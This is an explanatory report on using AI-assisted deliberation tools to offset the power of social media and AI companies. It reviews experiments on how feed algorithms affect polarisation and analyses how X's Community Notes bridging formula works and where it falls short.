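# AI and Deliberation Technology as a Counterweight to Platform Power: Arguments, Pilot Programmes and Criticisms

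## Platform power and the proposal to answer it with deliberation technology

Deliberation technology is software that helps large groups of people exchange reasons, find out where they agree and pass the result to someone with the authority to act on it. Some of it, such as the opinion-mapping program Polis, is more than a decade old. Newer tools rely on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text and able to summarise, draft and converse. Governments have used deliberation tools for tasks such as planning a town's future or rebuilding after a fire. Some political theorists, officials and engineers also want to use these tools to offset the power of the few companies that run social media and, increasingly, the AI systems that people consult.

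### Three powers of a platform company

Platform power is a company's ability to decide what its users see, what rules they follow and what data it keeps, without needing their consent. Users click to accept the terms of service and can leave, but they have no vote on those terms.

The most familiar of these powers is ranking. A social media service holds far more posts than anyone could read, so software has to put them in some order. Large services commonly use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. *Augmented Deliberation*, a chapter of the book *Plurality* by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the economist Glen Weyl and many collaborators, warns that such ranking favours like-minded content until different groups no longer share a picture of events, though it calls the findings on polarisation mixed. Whether or not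 ranking polarises people, the company has power over what they see because it chooses what the ranking optimises for and can change it.

Companies also set the rules on who may have an account, what speech to remove, who can reply to whom and how often one person may comment, and an owner can change them all. On a 2025 panel, published as The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, illustrated this with Elon Musk turning Twitter into X for political ends. Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* uses "centralizing" to describe the broader danger that a few systems shape the rules of social life for billions of people and leave them little scope to take part.

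Platforms also control data and advertising. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, they could have relied on fees, subscriptions or donations. They chose instead to use their data about users to sell those users' attention to advertisers. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told a US Senate hearing in 2018 that the company sells ads. In *Technology and democracy*, Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev (2021) describe an attention economy in which platforms make money from the time people spend on them. A company with that business model has a reason to rank content by how long it keeps people on the platform.

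The platforms' economic size is a matter for competition law, but *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (Foreign Affairs, 2021) identified a further danger in their control over political communication. More recent writers extend this concern to AI companies. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that a small number of private firms are in effect writing a new constitution for American life without input from citizens. These firms' products already reach a very large public. According to Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, Google's Gemini had more than 900 million, and Meta reported a billion for its own assistant.

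### Deliberation, selection by lot and bridging

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is probably the best-known advocate of using AI to widen deliberation. Her paper *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* defines deliberation as an exchange of reasons, arguments and justifications. Unlike polling, it gives people a chance to change their minds along the way. James Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist, devised a method called Deliberative Polling, in which organisers poll a random sample, give participants balanced information, small-group discussions and competing experts to question, and then poll them again. His *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020) describes a case from 2011, when the Japanese government was considering a switch to private pension accounts. Support for private accounts fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% afterwards,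 once participants had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves. The government ended up following the same logic, though this does not show that the poll caused its decision.

Collective intelligence refers to the hope that a group can reach better judgements than its members would alone. Parent (2026) argues in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process* that this requires a shared goal and enough diversity to avoid groupthink. The group also needs to stay small, because the burden of communication grows with the square of its size. Twelve people form 66 pairs, 150 form 11,175, and ten thousand form about 50 million.

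The standard answer to the problem of size is a mini-public, a small group chosen by lottery to mirror a population and deliberate on its behalf. One kind is the citizens' assembly, which typically has 50 to 200 members. By 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had counted nearly 600 cases of such groups advising on policy. The idea dates back to ancient Athens. Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, recounts that after orators had talked the Assembly into disastrous wars, the Athenians stopped letting it make laws by itself. Each proposal also needed majority approval from a randomly selected panel, the *nomothetai*, which first spent a day hearing the arguments for and against it.

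Selection by lot works as well for a large country as for a city, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's own size. If the people selected actually take part, the 95% margin of error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people in the sample. That is about 4.5 percentage points for 500 people and 10 points for 100, whether the population is 60,000 Athenians or 67 million French. A citizens' assembly of 100 is therefore a fairly imprecise way to measure a close division of opinion, though measurement is only part of its purpose.

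Bridging selects statements that win support from people who usually disagree, instead of the most popular ones. If a platform has 700 users in one camp and 300 in another, a partisan statement might please 95% of the larger camp and 5% of the smaller, or 680 people in all. A second statement might please 65% of each camp, or 650 people. Ranking by popularity would put the partisan statement first, but a bridging rule would rank the second one higher.

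### Fishkin's trilemma

Mini-publics leave almost everybody out, which is an example of what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Supporters of democracy want political equality (each person's views count the same), mass participation (most people take part) and deliberation, but familiar institutions achieve two of these at the expense of the third.

A random sample treats people equally, because everyone has the same chance of selection, and it can deliberate well. But millions who took no part must live with its conclusions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving such a body power to decide requires the rest of the public to defer blindly. Fishkin replies that governments must follow some version of public opinion, and that considered opinion is a better guide than an ordinary poll of people who have hardly thought about the question.

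Organisers can instead let anyone join the discussion, but this reduces equality because the people who volunteer differ from those who stay away. France tried something close to this in 2019, when President Emmanuel Macron responded to the Yellow Vest protests with a Great National Debate, which had about 10,000 town-hall meetings and a website for contributions. Landemore estimates that 1.5% of the population took part directly. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were overrepresented at the local meetings, and the working-class people from the urban fringes who had started the protests were largely missing. Much of the exercise also fell short on deliberation because website contributors could not reply to one another.

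Elections and referendums secure equality and participation, but they give voters little reason to think hard. A person with one vote among millions gains almost nothing from studying a complicated question. Economists call this rational ignorance.

Fishkin regards the trilemma as a generalisation about existing institutions, not a law of nature. In 2004, he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way out of it through a national holiday called Deliberation Day. The state would pay everyone to attend local gatherings of 500 people, which would split into groups of about a dozen. Critics dismissed the plan as utopian because of its cost. Fishkin's later answer was to hold the groups online with an automated moderator, which a Stanford team has since used in several Deliberative Polls.

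Advocates of AI generalise from that step. In *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) name three tasks that cost little per extra participant when software does them. An LLM can question people about their first reaction to a topic, so that they reflect before they argue. It can synthesise thousands of contributions into a short account of what the group said. It can also moderate by checking civility and sharing out chances to speak. They add that the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) expects structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, but warns that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern it.

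Landemore, whose own estimate is higher, concedes that an entire population cannot hold a single conversation, but suggests that randomly selected assemblies with rotating members might count as mass deliberation once 10 to 15% of the population had taken part. In France, 10% would be 6.7 million people, or 67,000 assemblies of 100, which is too many to staff with trained human facilitators.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers the three goals of the trilemma separately. An AI mediator could widen participation by handling more people, protect equality by weighing their views under an explicit voting rule, and improve deliberation by supplying trustworthy information. Progress on one goal can still undermine another. If a summary of a million comments drops minority views, a fault that Enríquez and colleagues report in LLM summaries,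 participation has grown but equality has suffered. Deliberation also takes time, which Plurality lists among the limits of its own proposal, and cheaper facilitation does not give citizens more of it.

### The advocates' argument

The full case for deliberation technology as a counterweight to platforms has no canonical statement. The version below combines arguments from its main texts.

1. A few companies run the systems through which billions of people get information and argue about public matters, and those people have little say in how the systems work. (Tang and Weyl's book starts from here, as does Stanger.)
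2. The design of these systems, and the advertising that pays for them, make it harder for people to reason together.
3. Given time, balanced information and fair rules of discussion, ordinary people can reach considered judgements, and laws that rest on such discussion have a stronger claim to obedience.
4. Deliberation has stayed small largely because people had to do the moderating, translating, reading and sorting. AI can take over much of that work.
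5. Officials have found it easy to ignore past consultations, in part because they could not make sense of the raw material. A clear map of opinion would give citizens' views a better chance of affecting decisions.
6. Governments that draw on such deliberation would have more of the legitimacy and knowledge they need to oversee technology companies.

Therefore democracies should invest in these tools.

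Enríquez and colleagues supply most of the detail for the second premise by describing four "frictions". Cognitive frictions are limits of the mind, such as tiring of complex material, favouring evidence for existing beliefs, and mistaking one source repeated five times for five sources. Social frictions arise between groups, as when partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Platform-design frictions come from engineering choices, such as unlimited commenting, which lets a few people crowd out the rest, and reply buttons that encourage quarrels. Market-incentive frictions arise because advertising revenue rewards platforms for holding attention rather than improving discussion. The cognitive and social frictions would also arise in any town hall meeting. The other two result from company decisions, so only they turn the complaint about public reasoning into a complaint about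 platform power.

The last two premises, which come chiefly from Landemore's *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), extend the argument from better discussion to a shift in power. Both depend entirely on uptake, meaning what the body with the power to decide did in response to the public's input. Without uptake, even a well-run consultation may amount to participation-washing, a show of listening with no effect on the decision. Enríquez and colleagues say little about uptake and make only modest claims for the fourth premise. In their reading, studies have shown that individual pieces of the technology work under favourable, well-planned conditions, but have not yet shown that they perform dependably in everyday use.

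Sympathisers also disagree about how much AI should do. Enríquez and colleagues accept software that finds agreement among statements people wrote, but are wary of software that writes the consensus for them. Parent would keep generative AI out of decision-making, arguing that an opaque process hides bias and blurs accountability. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, favour a hybrid approach that keeps people talking to one another. Landemore is willing to start with the AI companies' own chatbots.

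### Four ways a tool could limit platform power

Deliberation technology could act as a counterweight to platforms in several ways. It could help pass laws that bind platforms, change how platforms rank or label content, give the public a place to deliberate that no platform owns, or give the public a say in how AI companies' models behave. Success at one of these is not evidence that the others would work.

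One route is through law. A deliberative process finds a position that a divided public can accept, legislators turn it into a statute, and the company has to comply. Landemore had this route in mind in 2023 when predicting that "AI-empowered democracies" would enforce AI regulation better. Advocates most often cite Taiwan's use of Polis on the regulation of Uber. Crediting Polis would require evidence that a binding rule followed, that it constrained Uber, and that the deliberation affected the rule's content or its chances of passing.

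Platforms can also adopt the methods themselves. On X, Community Notes lets users propose corrections to posts and uses a bridging formula to decide which ones appear. Plurality proposes extending the principle from notes to the ranking of the feed. Puja Ohlhaver, a researcher at Harvard, argued on The UnPopulist's panel that platforms could gain reach by incorporating their participants' views, even as their chief executives lost influence. Such a change would directly affect what people see across the platform, but it would last only as long as the company wanted, unless an outside rule required the company to keep it.

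A forum outside the platforms avoids that dependence. Decidim, a participation platform that governments can run themselves, is open source, as is Polis, so anyone may inspect and adapt their code. Enríquez and colleagues argue that this keeps the infrastructure a public good under its communities' control. Social media companies also don't set the rules for discussion there. But the commercial feed continues as before, and a public forum reduces its power only if citizens and officials come to rely on the forum for something they used to use the feed for. If a commercial LLM writes the forum's summaries, an AI company also takes over part of the role that the forum took from the platforms.

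The fourth mechanism concerns the AI companies directly. Landemore's 2026 essay proposes writing a global constitution for AI in three stages. The first is a consultation through the companies' chatbots, which would produce a draft within months. The second is live online deliberation among participants, with AI facilitators. The third is a series of citizens' assemblies around the world, ending in a global assembly that could amend or replace the earlier texts. No court could enforce the constitution, but Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. In the first stage, the companies would own the chatbots that collect the answers and run the models that summarise them. Landemore relies on the United Nations, which would convene the final stage, to keep the companies from controlling the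 process.

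## What experiments show about the political effects of platform feeds

Advocates of deliberation technology assume that the design of social media makes it harder for people to reason together. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption by changing what volunteers see in their feeds and then surveying them. The main experiments all took place in the United States and measured effects on affective polarisation, which means dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

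### How a feed scores a post

Software that ranks posts by engagement first gathers candidates from the accounts a user follows and often from others. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, sharing or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

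Suppose a feed could show either of two posts about a new cycle lane. One calmly explains the cost, and the other attacks the people who want the lane. The probabilities and weights below are hypothetical.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score if every action counts 1 | Score if a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a share 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 12% | 1% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Angry post | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.65 |

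If a platform counts a reply as ten likes, an angry post can score more than twice as high as a calm post that would outrank it if replies and likes counted equally. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring anger, because a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggests that X's feed works somewhat like this. The feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' own values, perhaps because people reply to posts they dislike (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). The study covered 715 American users, and the effect was stronger among Democrats (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026).

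In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

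Users in this study rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, which gives some support to the defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. But they rated its political tweets lower. Ranking by users' stated preferences may not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

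### The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram

Milli's team recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. To look for lasting changes, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a set of experiments around the 2020 presidential election. They published the first results in 2023.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for part of their sample for three months. Some critics, including the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, had proposed this remedy (Tech Policy Press, *What can we learn from the first studies*). The sample had about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

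The project's own summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), implies that people with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the comparison group. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, from a base of 3.2% of the feed, but political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from a base of 2.6%. Affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. Because the chronological feed was better in some respects and worse in others, this result doesn't show that each change was harmless by itself.

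A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, again without a detectable effect on polarisation. Participants also ended up knowing less about the news. Lead author Andrew Guess explained to Princeton SPIA that reshared posts had carried some unreliable material but more from trustworthy outlets.

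*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from their own side, make them more extreme. For three months, the researchers demoted posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of some of the 23,377 users studied. Such posts made up 36% of what the treated users saw, against 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which excludes a large effect within three months but not a small one.

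Meta's part in the project drew criticism, although the company could not block publication and the academics had the final say over the text. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's rapporteur, Michael Wagner, who called the work rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, so the comparison group in the chronological feed experiment did not see the ordinary algorithm's feed for the whole study.

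### Two experiments on X

Later researchers found ways to work without a platform's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed and reorders it within seconds. An LLM checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

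The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users. After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feeds of one group for a week and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own controls. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

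The same study found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the cycle-lane example. This suggests that an engagement-ranked feed may spread hostility partly by promoting political posts in general.

Piccardi and colleagues altered X's feed, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested it as the company had built it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and the researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately.

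Turning on the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions to the right. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. The shares with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 41% and 33%. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

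The content of the feeds may explain why turning off the algorithm did so little. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The algorithm promoted activists on both sides, but people who switched to it became more likely to follow only the conservative ones. Because they kept following those activists, the activists' posts would still have reached them in a chronological feed. This suggests that a right to opt out of ranking is a weak remedy for people who have already used a ranked feed for years.

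The findings warrant caution because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose such a feed may react differently from those who accept the default. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues don't show that anyone at X intended the shift, and they cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

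### Feeds built to bridge divides

If hostile posts make people colder towards opponents, a feed could promote the opposite. The largest trial of that idea is the one Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and each of the others had one of five alternatives:

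- promote posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- do the same, and also demote insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity;
- replace some political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replace political posts with ones that an LLM predicts both sides would value;
- add news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

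Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That equals about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation, but it is very small compared with the differences between individuals. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the altered feeds had no effect.

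Only two of the rankings, the one that also demoted hostile posts and the one that added news, had a statistically significant effect by themselves. The fourth ranking, which is the closest to bridging in the strict sense, had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. It relied on an LLM's prediction of what both sides would value, whereas Community Notes, X's system for corrections, uses ratings from people who disagree. Overall, the trial found no improvement in news knowledge, empathy for the other side or attitudes to partisan violence, though general trust in other people rose slightly.

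Participants' time on the platforms changed little, falling by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rising by 19 seconds on X. This weakens the claim that a healthier feed must lose money. However, users reported slightly worse experiences, mostly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Also, 17,095 people installed the extension but the final survey received only 3,739 responses, so the results come from the more committed volunteers.

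### Why the results differ

Short exposure can't fully explain the null results of 2020, though the project's leaders offered it as an explanation. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week, whereas the 2020 project found none after three months on Facebook.

The type of change probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts from their first group's feeds and left the rest of the feed alone, while a chronological feed changes many things at once. Previous exposure to the algorithm matters too. In the Meta experiments, researchers could only switch off the algorithm for people who had long used it, and switching it off on X also had no political effect.

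Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. It made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020, according to Nyhan and colleagues, but about half of the posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. The studies counted political content differently, but the gap is still very large. Results also go out of date when a company changes its ranking. Facebook's algorithm made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), so the feed that researchers tested in 2020 has since changed.

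Whether a study reports an effect can depend on which outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues would have found no effect if they had asked only about party loyalty and dislike of opponents. Differences in statistical precision also make the studies look more contradictory than they are. Stray and colleagues found an effect so small that Nyhan and colleagues would have missed it, because the Nyhan study could exclude only effects more than four times as large.

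All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else goes on posting for the old algorithm, which may hide larger effects. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people also learn from the ranking which kinds of posts spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to read. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because anger spreads, the control group reads them too, so comparing the groups won't reveal the damage. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better across a whole platform for the same reason. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require changing everyone's feed, which only the company can do.

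The evidence for the advocates' premise is uneven. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, and on Twitter it favoured anger and hostility beyond what users had chosen to follow. Where researchers have found lasting effects on attitudes, they are small, and the clearest one, on X, was a shift in opinion to one side rather than a rise in mutual dislike. The premise is about whether people exchange reasons better or worse, which no experiment measured. The objection that companies choose the ranking without users' consent does not depend on these results.

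## Community Notes: users who disagree decide which corrections appear

X lets its users decide which corrections appear on posts, a decision that social media companies usually make themselves. Volunteers write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers' ratings determine which ones everyone sees. The scheme is a form of bridging, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. Twitter started it in January 2021 as Birdwatch and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company.

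### From proposal to display

Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded airport and says it is from this morning. A volunteer finds the same photo in a 2017 news report and wants to correct the post. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), the volunteer must have been active on X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record under the site's rules. New members can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once they reach a score of five, which they earn by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict on a note.

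The volunteer marks the post as misleading, explains where the photo comes from and links to the old report. For now, only other members can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the software needs at least five ratings before it can classify the note. It leaves out ratings from members who have rated fewer than ten notes or whose ratings stray too far from the consensus.

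The software shows a note under the post to all users only if it classes the note as "helpful". Notes classed as neither "helpful" nor "not helpful" wait for more ratings. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that an extra check keeps a note waiting if its early support comes mostly from one political side. A note's status can change as ratings arrive, but it usually locks after two weeks (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025).

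Members don't have to give each other reasons, so the process falls short of deliberation. Some still argue by writing notes that begin with "NNN", short for "note not needed".

### The bridging formula

X's software fits a model to the record of past ratings. For each member and each note, it predicts a rating on a scale where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

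The first term, μ, is the general level of ratings across the scheme, and the rater intercept measures how generously a particular member rates. The two factors are positions on a scale that the software works out from the ratings, so people who tend to approve of the same notes end up on the same side. The product of the factors is positive when a member and a note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The scale often resembles the divide between left and right, but Bertani and colleagues caution that it may also reflect other disagreements.

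A note's intercept is the support left after the model accounts for everything else. In X's main model, a note appears if its intercept is at least 0.40. The fitting procedure penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

In a simple example, μ is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, and 80% of raters have a factor of +1 while the other 20% have a factor of −1.

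| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Note factor | 0.7 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the plus side | 0.2 + 0.10 + 0.7 = 1.00 | 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 |
| Predicted rating from the minus side | 0.2 + 0.10 − 0.7 = −0.40 | 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 |
| Average over all raters | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Appears on X? | No | Yes |

Note A has the higher average only because the plus side is larger. Note B appears because both sides find it fairly helpful. (The formula allows predictions below the bottom of the scale, such as −0.40, which amounts to a firm "not helpful".)

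The size of each camp doesn't affect the result in this example. Taking the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings cancels out the factors, so the note intercept is that midpoint minus 0.2. If everyone on the plus side rates a note helpful, 20% of the minus side must also do so for the note to reach an intercept of 0.40, because (1 + 0.2) / 2 − 0.2 = 0.40. The penalty on intercepts makes the required share somewhat higher. A majority therefore can't publish a note if the minority unites against it.

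### The switch from majority rule

Birdwatch originally used a much simpler rule, which classed a note as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. A camp that supplied 84% of the raters could therefore get a note classed as helpful without anyone else's agreement. Twitter replaced this rule with the bridging formula on 28 February 2022. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 English-language notes.

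Contributors became less neatly divided into two camps, but they disapproved of each other's notes more often. On a scale where 0 means no more division than chance would produce and 1 means a perfect split, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative relationships, in which one contributor mostly rated another's notes unhelpful, rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the entry rules may explain this rise. New members earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting one flaw in a note takes less work than checking all its sources.

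The notes did not clearly improve. The researchers had outsiders judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a weak test of how well the bridging rule filters notes, because the sample came from all the notes people wrote, not just those Twitter displayed.

The study also does not prove that the new rule caused the change in behaviour. The number of people submitting ratings roughly doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813, and other things on Twitter changed too. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods, so a change in membership is a less likely explanation.

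### What a note does to a post

In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023. Notes appeared on 6,753 of them. The researchers compared each of these with an average of posts that had similar histories of views, likes and reposts but whose proposed notes never appeared.

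In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than its comparison, but only 14% fewer views. Notes therefore do more to discourage people from endorsing a post than to stop them seeing it. The comparison could mislead if posts whose notes win agreement differ from posts whose notes don't. But when the researchers treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, as expected if the comparisons were sound.

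Over a post's whole life, a note reduced reposts by only 11%. Together, the two figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. Speed makes a large difference:

| Age of the post when the note appeared | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 25% |
| 12–23 hours | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | None |

A displayed note can also make the conversation more hostile. Mohammadi and colleagues describe research in which anger in the replies to a post rose by 13% and moral outrage by 16% after a note appeared, even though raters had agreed that the note was helpful.

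### Corrections that arrive late or never

Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3% of notes reached helpful status over the first four years. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.6% ever had one displayed, after an average delay of 26 hours. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) measured a median delay of 15.6 hours in the year to March 2025. A post typically gets half its reposts within about six hours.

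Many proposed notes are poor or unnecessary, so a low display rate is not a fault in itself, but the formula also holds back accurate notes on divisive subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, examined the 25 notes about the 2024 US elections that drew the most ratings. They judged 11 accurate and necessary, but X had displayed only two of those. They also collected 50 widely seen posts containing false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% had a visible note, with a median delay of 46 hours. These samples are small and the findings rest on the analysts' judgement, but the election result is what one would expect from the formula when each camp rates according to its loyalties.

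The notes that do appear have a good reputation. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on vaccine misinformation were accurate, and research showing that people across the political spectrum trust notes more than simple warning labels. They suspect that this trust depends partly on leaving the most contested claims without notes. If X lowered the threshold to cover more of these claims, confidence in all notes might fall.

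Coverage also varies by language. Stewart and colleagues counted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025, about 62% of them in English. Fewer than 700 were in Indian languages, although India is among the countries with the most posts on X. A bridging rule can weigh opposing views only where enough people express them. X uses more lenient models for places and languages with few contributors, but 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none displayed.

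### The most active raters

Anyone who meets the conditions may join, but a small group supplies most of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth of raters were more politically polarised than the rest and leaned Republican on average.

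To measure the influence of the most active raters, the researchers reran X's published code without them. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) would no longer have been shown. Removing the top 10,000, who are less than 1% of all raters, changed much more. Of the notes labelled "not helpful" in either the original or the new run, only 69% had that label in both.

The simulation shows that the scheme depends heavily on a few volunteers. It does not show that they push verdicts towards their own side, because a note still needs some support from their opponents. Losing any large number of ratings would affect notes close to the threshold, so deleting the same number at random would be a useful comparison. The simulation also reopened old notes that X's live system would have locked.

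Organised groups can more directly exploit how easy it is to block a note. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers whose post called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" weather event. When a note appeared under the post, the influencer asked followers to vote the note down. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note later disappeared. The researchers found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had successfully manipulated the scheme.

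### AI note writers

Community Notes relies on volunteers, which made it an obvious candidate for automation. X accepted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, and outside developers and researchers can now run their own. From then until March 2026, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those displayed, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

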